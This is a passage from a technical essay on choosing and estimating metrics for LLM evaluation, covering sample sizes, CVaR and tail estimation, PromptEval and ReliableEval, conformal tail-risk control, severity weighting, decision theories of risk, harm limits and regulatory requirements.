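The total depends on how precise the answer has to be. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for evaluating software-engineering systems, rejects rules such as "always run the benchmark 100 times" and ties the number of runs to the required precision and the cost. For a 95% margin of error around an average,

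number of independent results = (1.96 × standard deviation / margin)²

At 70% accuracy, this gives about 320 results for a margin of 5 points, 900 for 3 points and 8,100 for 1 point.

### The worst ten prompts

Tail metrics use only a small part of the data. The worst 5% of 200 prompts is ten prompts, so CVaR at the 5% level is an average of ten numbers.

System B from the earlier sections scores 57 on 96% of prompts and 7 on the rest, so its true CVaR at this level is 17. In a test of 200 prompts, it fails on eight on average. With eight failures, the ten worst scores are eight 7s and two 57s, which average 17, but one failure more or fewer changes that average by 5 points. There is a 19% chance of five or fewer failures, which would give an estimate of 32 or higher.

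Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for this uncertainty in large samples. Turned around for scores where higher is better, it is

standard error of CVaR = standard deviation of the capped scores / (tail share × √n)

where capping means lowering every score above the quantile to the quantile. For B, this is 9.8/(0.05 × √200), or 14 points. The standard error of B's mean from the same test is only 0.7 points.

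The estimate is also slightly too optimistic. Once B has failed ten times, further failures can't lower the average of the ten worst scores, so unlucky samples don't fully balance lucky ones. Over many tests of 200 prompts, B's estimated CVaR would average 19 instead of 17.

Noise in the individual scores has the opposite effect, making the worst results look worse than they are. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of success on every prompt, and the evaluator runs each of 200 prompts ten times. The ten prompts with the lowest observed success rates will average just under 40% because of bad luck. If the evaluator ran those ten again, the new runs would average about 70%. Evaluators should therefore rerun the lowest-scoring prompts before concluding that they are hard.

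### When a test finds no failures

If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate ε is about 3/n at 95% confidence. This limit is the value of ε at which the chance of no failures, (1 − ε)^n, equals 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Twenty clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, and 200 with a rate of 1.5%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take three million trials without a failure, which is why the forecasting methods in the previous section are attractive. The trials also have to be drawn independently from the kind of use the estimate is meant to cover. Running 20 prompts 50 times each can give 1,000 clean results, but it tests only 20 prompts.

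The same rule applies to the worst score. After 100 randomly chosen wordings, up to 3% of all possible wordings could still score worse than the worst one tested.

### Bootstrap intervals and tiers

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a separate formula for each metric. For a 200-prompt test, the evaluator randomly draws 200 prompts from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the metric. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% interval. If each prompt has several runs or wordings, the evaluator should draw whole prompts with all their results. Otherwise the calculation treats related results as independent, and the interval is too narrow.

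A bootstrap can only reuse outcomes that the test has already produced. After 200 prompts without a failure, every redrawn sample also has a failure rate of zero, so the interval has no width, even though the true rate could be 1.5%. For the same reason, the bootstrap can't show how far the true worst score might be below the worst observed score.

Abhishek and colleagues used bootstrap intervals for CVaR to sort their 11 models into tiers. Models whose intervals don't overlap go into different tiers, and the order of the others stays undecided. This rule is stricter than testing the difference directly. For two independent and equally precise estimates, the intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 3.9 times the standard error of either estimate, while the threshold for a direct test is 2.8 times. The stricter rule is useful when there are many comparisons. Eleven models form 55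 pairs, so if all the models were equal, direct tests at the 5% level would produce nearly three false differences on average, and the overlap rule about 0.3. For a choice between two systems, bootstrapping the difference between their scores on the same prompts is better.

Abhishek and colleagues add that users may treat models in the same tier as interchangeable. That goes too far, because intervals also overlap when a test is too small to detect a real difference. Tiers may not be well defined either. If three systems have intervals of 40–50, 48–58 and 56–66, the middle one overlaps both others, but the first and third are clearly different. Tiers are useful for ruling out clearly worse systems when the data can't rank the rest.

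### Estimating 100 templates from 200 answers

Testing 100 templates on every question costs 100 times as much as testing one. Maia Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, asks only a small sample of the questions under each template and predicts the rest. It assumes that each template has a level of helpfulness, θ, and each question a level of difficulty, β, with

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

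If θ is 1, the model has a 73% chance on a question with a β of 0 and a 27% chance on one with a β of 2. The method works as follows:

1. Spread the available tests evenly over the templates and questions.
2. Estimate every θ and β from the results. Features of the template's text, such as line breaks or a numerical summary of its meaning, can help to estimate θ.
3. For each template, combine the real results with predictions for the questions it wasn't tested on.
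4. Sort the estimated template scores and read off the quantiles.

With 200 tests and 100 templates, each template gets only two answers. Averaging them would give every template a score of 0%, 50% or 100%, and if the true accuracy were 70%, about 9% of templates would score zero by chance. PromptEval does better because it also uses each answer to learn how difficult the question is, which helps estimate the accuracy of all the other templates.

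Maia Polo and colleagues compared estimates from 200 (roughly 1% of the full number), 400, 800 and 1,600 tests per task on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY. They measured error as the average gap between the estimated and true quantiles, and PromptEval generally had a much smaller error than simple averaging. The estimated median was accurate with 200 tests, but extreme quantiles usually needed more. For all of MMLU, they consider as many tests as two full single-template evaluations enough to estimate quantiles accurately over 100 templates. PromptEval's advantage over simple averaging shrank when they kept only a fifth of the templates.

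A risk-averse user cares most about the low quantiles, which are harder to estimate. The formula also assumes that a better template is better on every question, but Sadrieh found that about half of the effect of templates varied from question to question. Predictions for single questions will therefore often be wrong, but the errors can cancel in a template's average, which is probably why the method still worked well.

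### Choosing the number of rewordings

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) starts from the required precision. It uses the method of moments, which estimates the mean and variance of scores across all possible rewordings of a prompt by the mean and variance across a random sample of them. It suggests an error of at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 90%.

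One way to find the necessary sample size is to run a reference model on 100 random rewordings of a whole benchmark and treat the result as the truth. The next step is to take subsets of 1, 2, 3 and more rewordings and measure how far each subset's mean and variance are from those of the full 100. The necessary sample size is the smallest at which 95% of subsets are within 0.01. In tests of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3, this number depended on both the model and the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many rewordings as the 70B model, so a cheap model may give a conservative estimate for an expensive one from the same family. Running the 70B model as the reference cost $420, compared with $60 to $100 for each of the other commercial services.

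The procedure's estimate can never exceed 100 rewordings, because a subset of 100 is the whole reference set and has no error. The estimate is therefore too low when scores vary a lot. The table compares the estimate with the number that standard sampling theory gives for the mean.

| Standard deviation between rewordings | Needed for an error of 1 point | Found by the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16 | 14 |
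| 3 points | 35 | 26 |
| 5 points | 97 | 50 |
| 10 points | 385 | 80 |

The tolerance of 0.01 for the variance is also too loose. A standard deviation of 5 points is a variance of 0.0025, so even an estimate of zero would meet it. In practice, the method controls the error of the mean but provides little information about the variance or the tail. Its advantage over PromptEval is that it works directly with graded scores and needs no assumption about how templates and questions combine.

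### A guarantee about the tail

The methods above only measure a system. Chen and colleagues adjust it so that its tail risk stays below a chosen limit. Higher scores are worse here. Their method needs a cheap automatic harm score, such as a toxicity classifier's, and human ratings for a sample of prompts:

1. Generate several answers to each prompt in the sample and have people rate them all.
2. For each possible cut-off on the automatic score, keep the answers below it and record the worst human rating among them.
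3. Calculate the CVaR of these worst ratings over all prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cut-off for which this total, and the total for every lower cut-off, is within the limit.

In use, the system generates answers until one scores below the cut-off. If the limit is 0.25 and the confidence level is 95%, then at most 5% of calibration samples would lead to a cut-off with a true CVaR above 0.25. The guarantee holds even if the automatic score matches human judgment poorly, but the system then has to discard more answers.

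The guarantee holds only if the prompts in the sample are independent draws from the same population as the prompts in use, the human ratings are the right measure of harm, and nobody trained the automatic scorer on the calibration data. The theorem for the recommended version also holds only as the sample size approaches infinity, although the introduction states that the guarantees hold for finite samples.

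Two alternative versions hold for finite samples but are more conservative. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution can be from the true one. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, that distance is 1.8 percentage points, so the calculation has to assume the maximum harm for the worst 1.8% of prompts. With 200 prompts it is 9.6 points, so a bound on CVaR for the worst 10% would have to assume the maximum for nearly all of them, which makes it practically useless.

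Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 10,000 prompts, using 6,000 to set the cut-off and the rest to check it. All three versions kept CVaR within the limit on average, and the recommended one discarded the fewest answers. The toxicity classifier Detoxify took the place of human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it served as the automatic scorer. The test therefore supports the mathematics but doesn't show how well the method works with real raters. Like SHARP, the method rewards refusals because it counts them as harmless.

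### False findings about the shape of the tail

CVaR gives the average outcome in the tail, but some researchers also want to know the tail index, ξ, which describes how quickly outcomes become rarer as they get worse. It is 0 if their frequency falls exponentially, positive if extreme outcomes are more common than that, and negative if outcomes can't get worse than some fixed limit.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether ξ adds information beyond the mean and CVaR. It used toxicity scores for four open models, with 30,000 prompts each, and fixed most of the rules in advance. Two models are compared only if they are practically equal in mean and CVaR, meaning that the whole interval for each difference lies within a set tolerance. This is a much better test of equality than checking whether intervals overlap. Each model also needs at least 500 results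 in the tail, a good fit to the assumed type of curve, and an estimate of ξ that stays stable when the start of the tail moves slightly. The difference in ξ then has to exceed 0.10, and the intervals for ξ can't overlap.

These rules caught three apparent findings:

- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 results in the tail, which gives a standard error of about 0.25 for such a difference.
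- All four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. This came from the classifier's scale, which stops at 1. On a scale without that limit, ξ was between −0.18 and 0.
- Two models differed by 0.14 when the tail was the worst 3% of results, but the estimate wasn't stable when the tail was slightly larger or smaller.

No pair of models passed every test, but only one pair was similar enough in mean and CVaR to qualify. Its difference was 0.095, just below the threshold, and the rules would detect a true difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time. Zhou therefore treats the result as a failure to find a difference, not as proof that none exists. Under a second scorer, which measured how improbable each text was under another model, the data never fitted the assumed curve, so the shapes couldn't be compared.

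By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ takes about 1,570 tail results per model, which means 31,400 prompts if the tail is the worst 5% of results. Few evaluations are that large. Where ξ adds nothing, Zhou recommends the CVaR and dominance methods that Nitsure and colleagues use.

### Prompts unlike those in real use

All these calculations assume that the tested prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter. Suppose a system is 80% accurate on clean prompts and 60% accurate on prompts with typos, and half of its users make typos. Its true accuracy is 70%, but a test of 10,000 clean prompts would give about 80%, with a margin of error of less than one point. Testing more clean prompts would shrink the margin without correcting the estimate.

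If the test includes some prompts of each type and the evaluator knows how common each type is in use, weighting the results can correct the average. But if only 100 of the 10,000 prompts have typos, the standard error of the weighted average is about 2.5 points, roughly what 350 representative prompts would give. Weighting can't correct for types missing from the test, and rare types that nobody thought to include may be the ones in the tail.

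Methods that test many wordings are limited by how well those wordings represent what users write. Lior and colleagues treat every rewording as equally likely, although users prefer some to others. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is now choosing a set of templates rather than a single one. Their 5% quantile describes performance on the worst templates in the set, and it applies to users only to the extent that they write prompts like those.

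## Which metric should a developer or a user choose?

If one system has second-order dominance over another, any risk-averse developer or user can prefer it without choosing a metric. Otherwise, the choice of metric depends on who writes the prompts, how much harm each kind of failure causes and who bears that harm.

### Who chooses the prompt?

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that different uses call for different metrics. A developer who ships one fixed prompt template can ignore low scores on other templates, because users will not encounter those templates.

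The best template's score is usually higher than its true accuracy, because luck partly determines which template scores highest. Suppose ten templates all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer tests each on a different set of 100 questions. The highest score will be about 77% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the winning template on new questions. In this example, it would score about 70% on them.

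The search can take fairly few tests. For OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues tried every template on 10 questions, tested the best 100 on another 10, and ran only the best 10 on the remaining questions. With 175 templates and 100 questions, this takes 3,550 tests instead of 17,500. Even with a fixed template, users' own text varies, so the developer should also check the lower tail over realistic inputs.

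When users write the whole prompt, the most relevant metrics are the average and the lower tail over the prompts they send, weighted by how common each wording is. For model developers, reporting the average over paraphrases, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise, is clearly better than reporting the score for one instruction. For four older OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instructions scored higher than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For the davinci model, they scored 21 points higher on average.

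But the average alone isn't enough. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it as a measure of robustness partly because it reduces the influence of outliers, which a user who happens to write an outlying prompt would want to know about. The average can also mislead application developers, who need only one good template. Anyone who has computed an average over paraphrases could also publish the best score and a low quantile from the same data.

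When a system may face attackers, the relevant metric is its worst-case performance. If a system refuses 99% of attack prompts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. A longer search may also find a worse failure, so evaluators should report how often attackers succeed within a stated number of attempts. Ordinary reliability scores can't replace this measurement, and Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial attacks from theirs.

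### How bad is each outcome?

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose instead that a good answer is worth +1, a poor one −1 and a harmful one −C, where C is a number the evaluator has to choose. Two invented systems, P and Q, give these results:

| System | Good | Poor | Harmful | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 97% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.941 − 0.001C |
| Q | 92% | 7.99% | 0.01% | 0.8401 − 0.0001C |

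The averages are equal when 0.0009C = 0.1009, so Q is better once C exceeds about 112.

Most people would find it hard to name a value for C directly, so it may help to count answers instead. Over 10,000 uses, switching from P to Q turns 500 good answers and nine harmful ones into poor ones. Q is therefore worth choosing if preventing one harmful answer justifies making about 56 good ones poor. It probably does for a tool that suggests drug doses, but probably not for one that suggests film titles.

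A severity scale with only a few steps can decide this question without the evaluator intending it. On the scale that Rabanser and colleagues use for rule violations, the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest. If an evaluator used that ratio here, a harmful answer would be four times as far below a good one as a poor answer is. C would then be 7, and P would win easily.

Luck can also decide the comparison if the test is small. If each system answers 1,000 prompts, there is a one in three chance that neither gives a harmful answer. P would then look better for every value of C.

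### Severity and risk aversion

An evaluator is risk-averse when they give bad outcomes more weight than their value and probability alone would justify, for example by using CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes. An evaluator who gives harmful answers a large negative value, such as by setting C at 200, and then averages over all outcomes is still risk-neutral.

| Metric | Q is better once C exceeds |
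|---|---|
| Mean | 112 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 112 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 45 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 |

The worst 10% of answers gives the same threshold as the mean because the other 90% are good for both systems. When C is above 112, Q is at least as good at every tail level, so every risk-averse user should prefer it. Risk aversion affects the choice only when C is between 1 and 112.

An evaluator can easily count the same caution twice. Suppose a company's best estimate of C is 30. Its safety team doubles this to 60 and its analysts use the worst 5% instead of the mean, each as a precaution. Either change alone would leave P ahead, but together they put Q ahead. Double counting can also happen when an evaluator converts scores to a concave utility and then applies a tail metric to those utilities.

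SHARP, the harm benchmark by Abhishek and colleagues, gives extra weight to severe results at four stages. It combines related ratings with a formula that emphasises large ones, gives more weight to the harshest of the three judges, takes a logarithm that stretches the top of the scale, and then averages only the worst 5% of prompts. There are reasons for each stage, but a reader would struggle to work out how many mild problems count as much as one severe problem in the final figure, which is what someone choosing between P and Q needs to know.

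It is safer to estimate the severity of each outcome as honestly as possible first, then add any extra caution in one clearly labelled step.

### Who bears the loss?

If C is 50, P averages 0.891 per answer, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Over a million independent uses, the standard deviation of the average is only 0.0016. The developer can expect about 1,000 harmful answers, and almost certainly between 900 and 1,100, so the total harm is predictable for the developer.

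A user who asks P one question has a 0.1% chance of a loss of 50, and the other 999,999 uses don't reduce that loss. Frequent use doesn't necessarily help. Someone who asks 1,000 questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from P and a 10% chance from Q. If the first harmful answer causes an injury, later good answers won't undo it.

The developer's predictability depends on independence. If the outcomes of any two uses have a correlation of ρ and each has a variance of σ², the variance of the average over n uses is

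σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the variance of the average approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With a correlation of just 0.01, the average over a billion uses is as uncertain as the average over 100 independent ones. A faulty update or a weakness shared by every copy of a model could create such a correlation, and the developer would then face its own tail risk.

Pooling also doesn't justify ignoring users' risk aversion. If the developer fully compensates everyone it harms, users face no risk, and the developer can reasonably use the average cost. Full compensation is possible for a wrongly priced ticket but not for a serious injury. When users bear the loss, the developer should average the users' utilities, which already include their dislike of risk.

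Developers may prefer to base C on their own losses rather than their users'. Suppose a harmful answer costs a user 200 and the company bears only a quarter of this, through refunds and lost business. The company's C is then 50, so it prefers P, although its users would be better off with Q. Abhishek and colleagues warn that developers' audits of their own systems are open to conflicts of interest, and such a conflict could go unnoticed in the choice of C.

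Legal liability reduces the gap. Pan and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American Bar Association article on the ruling, which confirmed that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell customers. Customers can also protect themselves by asking for separate rates of good, poor and harmful answers and applying their own value of C.

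### Should bad outcomes count for more than their utility?

The case for using CVaR in addition to severity weights depends on a long-standing dispute about rational choice. In expected-utility theory, risk aversion comes only from the shape of the utility function, so the theory doesn't justify adding a tail metric to the weights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the main objection with two coffee drinkers. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy both cups equally but wants to be sure of getting one. Expected-utility theory has to describe them with the same curved utility function, although the second cup is worth less than the first only to the drinker who can't tolerate it.

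The economist Maurice Allais found choices that no utility function can explain. People choose between two pairs of lotteries:

- L1 pays $5 million with 10% probability, and L2 pays $1 million with 11% probability. Both pay nothing otherwise.
- L3 pays $1 million with 89% probability, $5 million with 10% and nothing with 1%. L4 pays $1 million for certain.

Most people choose L1 and L4. If u is utility and amounts are in millions, choosing L1 implies that 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) is greater than 0.11u(1). Choosing L4 implies the opposite.

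*Risk and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists three possible responses: reject expected-utility theory, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. Defenders of the theory often redescribe the outcomes, arguing that winning nothing in L3 is worse than winning nothing in L1 because the loser of L3 gave up a certain million and will regret it. Critics worry that if theorists can always add feelings like regret, the theory no longer rules anything out. Redescription is at least practical for an AI evaluator, who can include in C any extra blame a hospital would suffer for picking the riskier of two systems.

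#### Yaari's dual theory

In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, Yaari (1987) kept the value of money linear and changed the treatment of probabilities. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) explains that expected-utility theory magnifies the effects of bad outcomes, while Yaari's theory assumes that a cautious person overstates the probability of those outcomes. *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions* (2023) proves that each theory can be derived from the other.

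*Rationalizing Investors Choice* (2013) gives the formula for outcomes that are never negative:

value = ∫₀^∞ w(1 − F(x)) dx

F(x) is the share of outcomes at or below x, and w is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and adjusts z, the probability of doing better than x. If w(z) = z, the value is the mean. If w is 0 until z reaches 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1, the value is the CVaR for the worst 10%.

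System B from the earlier sections scores 7 on 4% of prompts and 57 on the rest. It always gets the first 7 points, and gets the next 50 with probability 0.96. Since w(0.96) = 0.6, its value is 7 + 0.6 × 50 = 37, which equals the CVaR calculated earlier.

The two theories differ in which kind of mixing should leave a preference unchanged. In expected-utility theory, someone who prefers X to Y should still prefer X when a coin toss decides whether they get their choice or a third prospect. In Yaari's theory, they should still prefer X when the payments are combined, so that they receive, say, half of their choice plus half of the third prospect. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) states Yaari's condition for prospects that rise and fall together. For AI systems, that would mean systems that do well and badly on the same prompts.

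One objection is that the theory can lead to strange choices. *Rationalizing Investors Choice* describes a result by He and Zhou for an investor who uses w(z) = z^γ with γ greater than 1, which should make the investor cautious. Yet the investor's best investment pays a fixed sum if the market does well enough and nothing otherwise. This problem matters less to an evaluator choosing between finished systems, because none of them is likely to have such an extreme distribution. A developer who trains a system to maximise the metric is closer to the investor's position.

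Another objection is that adding an unrelated outcome to both options can reverse their ranking. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* proves that, among metrics of Yaari's type, only the mean always keeps its ranking when the added outcome is independent. For example, if one system always scores 1 and another scores 100 on 90% of tasks and 0 on the rest, their CVaRs at the 10% level are 1 and 0. If we add to each the score of a second, independent task, which is 100 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise, the CVaR of the total is 1 with the first system and 90 with the second.

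An evaluator who uses CVaR should apply it to the total loss that a user bears, which requires knowing what that total includes. For a patient who asks one medical question, it may be the loss from a single answer. For a company that processes thousands of invoices, it is the loss over the whole year, and a CVaR calculated per invoice would be far too cautious.

#### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

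The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps both tools. Outcomes have utilities, which may be curved, and a separate function r describes how much a person cares about results that only the luckier cases reach. With outcomes sorted from worst to best,

value = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of getting at least xᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

The sum runs from the second-worst outcome to the best. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², it is the average of the lower of two random draws, and r(p) = p^k gives the average of the lowest of k draws. This offers an evaluator a concrete way to choose r. Applied to A (50 on 90% of prompts, 100 on the rest) and B, with scores as utilities, it gives:

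| Value is the average of | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| The lowest of two | 50.5 | 53.1 |
| The lowest of three | 50.1 | 51.2 |
| The lowest of four | 50.0 | 49.5 |

Buchak's formula also allows the Allais choices. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 1.8 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, L1 scores higher than L2 (0.018 against 0.012), and L4 scores higher than L3 (1 against 0.988).

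The most widely discussed objection is that people who follow such a theory may not carry out their own plans. Suppose someone has an 89% chance of receiving $1 million. Otherwise they must choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. In advance, this is the choice between L4 and L3, so they plan to take the certain million. But if they then have to choose, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 1.8, or about 1.49, against 1 for the certain million, so they now want to gamble.

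A defender can reply that a rational person should make a plan and stick to it. Evaluators can do this more easily than most people, because an organisation can commit to its metric in writing before testing. But sticking to a plan doesn't show that the plan was wise. In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) conclude that no existing theory handles risk adequately. They consider expected-utility theory too restrictive and also find fault with Buchak's alternative.

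An evaluator can often avoid choosing between expected utility and Buchak's theory. For P and Q, using the lower of two draws reduces the threshold for C from 112 to 106, and using the lowest of ten reduces it to 69. People's estimates of C could easily differ by a factor of ten, so in this example it would be better to spend time estimating the harm than choosing between the two theories. The choice of metric matters more when an extreme tail metric is an option, since CVaR for the worst 1% reduces the threshold to 1.

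A reasonable default is to report the severity-weighted average and, where individuals bear severe losses without compensation, a tail metric beside it.

### Limits and trade-offs

In the values of P and Q, enough good answers can outweigh harm. Some evaluators reject this tradeoff and set a limit instead, as Abhishek and colleagues suggest for CVaR and Rabanser and colleagues suggest for safety. With a limit of 0.05% on harmful answers, P fails and Q passes, whatever the value of C.

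A limit is useful when people disagree about how heavily to weigh a harm but can agree on how often they would tolerate it, or when a law or contract sets a maximum. It is also harder for a company to argue its way around. But a limit can give similar systems opposite results. If an evaluator limited SHARP's CVaR to 3.88, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pass with 3.87 and Qwen3 would fail with 3.90, though the difference is too small to justify treating them differently. A pure limit also gives developers no credit for reducing harm further once their system has passed.

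Limits on rare events also take many trials to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of answers are harmful, an evaluator needs about 6,000 independent trials with no harmful answers. Q, whose true rate is a fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 6,000 trials and failing the test. A larger test that allowed a few harmful answers would be less likely to fail Q. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which nobody could verify by random trials alone.

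The two approaches work well together. The evaluator can first exclude systems that exceed the limit, allowing for sampling error, and then compare the rest by an average that still penalizes harm. If the average left out harm, a system just inside the limit could beat a much safer one by giving slightly more good answers.

### Review, retries and refusals

Users don't always act on a system's first answer, and how they use it can matter more than the choice of metric. The table shows, for each of three arrangements, the value of C above which Q is better.

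| Arrangement | Q is better once C exceeds |
|---|---|
| The user acts on every answer | 112 |
| A reviewer catches 90% of harmful answers, which then count as poor | 1,112 |
| The user notices every poor answer and retries once | 11 |

P is the better choice when answers are reviewed, because review removes most of its harmful answers. If users can retry instead, Q is better, because retries fix most of its poor answers but can't undo a harmful answer from either system. The retry figure leaves out any time or money spent on retrying and treats the second attempt as independent of the first.

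Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for systems that act without supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. The evaluator should measure how many of the agent's errors the reviewer catches instead of assuming a rate, because people may check less carefully as they come to trust a system. Pan and colleagues list this tendency, known as automation bias, among the causes of AI failures.

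Developers and users need to give refusals their own score. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the question to a person. That makes sense if a person is available, but otherwise a refusal may be as bad as a poor answer.

If a refusal is worth 0, a system that refuses everything has a higher average value than P when C exceeds 941, and a higher average value than Q when C exceeds 8,401. Its CVaR for the worst 1% is better than that of P or Q at any positive C. A customer who sets a tail limit should therefore also require a minimum share of useful answers.

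### When developers optimise the metric

Publishing a metric gives developers a reason to improve their scores, sometimes without improving the system. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security. A developer could reduce the spread across wordings by lowering performance on the best ones, or improve a harm score through needless refusals. If the test wordings are public, the developer could train on them and leave the model just as sensitive to other wordings.

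Testing on fresh prompts is the simplest defence against memorisation. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeated testing over time and benchmarks that generate new variants, for instance by renaming data fields or injecting faults. NIST, the US standards agency, announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data from developers, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. Hidden data prevents memorisation, but it can't correct a badly chosen metric. For that problem, it helps to report several figures that are hard to improve at each other's expense, such as the average, a tail metric and the refusal rate.

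### Do official rules require a particular metric?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The article doesn't specify an average, a worst case or any other statistic, but developers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*).

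The Act also asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*). According to the Act's preamble, the appropriate level of accuracy and robustness depends on a system's intended purpose and the state of the art (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define either term. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, treats the suitability of an accuracy threshold as a case-by-case question in its guide, *Article 15*.

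This flexibility is sensible because no single statistic would suit both a grading tool and a medical one. But it leaves much of the choice to the developer, who has the conflict of interest described above. A developer could declare an accurate average from one well-chosen template and tell customers very little about how the system performs on the wordings they will use.

NIST's guidance in the United States is voluntary. NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes preliminary practices for testing language models and agents. Researchers at Princeton University responded that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective. In August 2026, NIST introduced a broader testing framework, TEVV-Athlon, designed to be adapted to each application. Under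 both the Act and this guidance, developers and customers still have to choose a metric for the use they have in mind.

### From situation to metric

| Situation | Main metric | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| A developer uses one fixed template | Severity-weighted average with the best template, measured on new questions | Lower tail over realistic user inputs |
| A company releases a model for many uses | Average over many wordings | Best score and a low quantile |
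| Users write their own prompts and mistakes are mild | Average over the real mix of prompts | Results for common groups of prompts |
| Individuals bear severe losses | Severity-weighted average | CVaR and the refusal rate |
| Attackers choose the prompts | Attackers' success rate within a stated number of attempts | Severity of the worst answers found |
| The same task must succeed every time | pass^k, with k set to the number of repetitions | Which tasks always fail |
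| Users can recognise failures and retry safely | pass@k | Cost of the extra attempts |
| A law or contract limits harm | Upper confidence limit on the harm rate | Severity-weighted average among systems that pass |
| Errors in either direction are equally bad | Variance across wordings | Average error |
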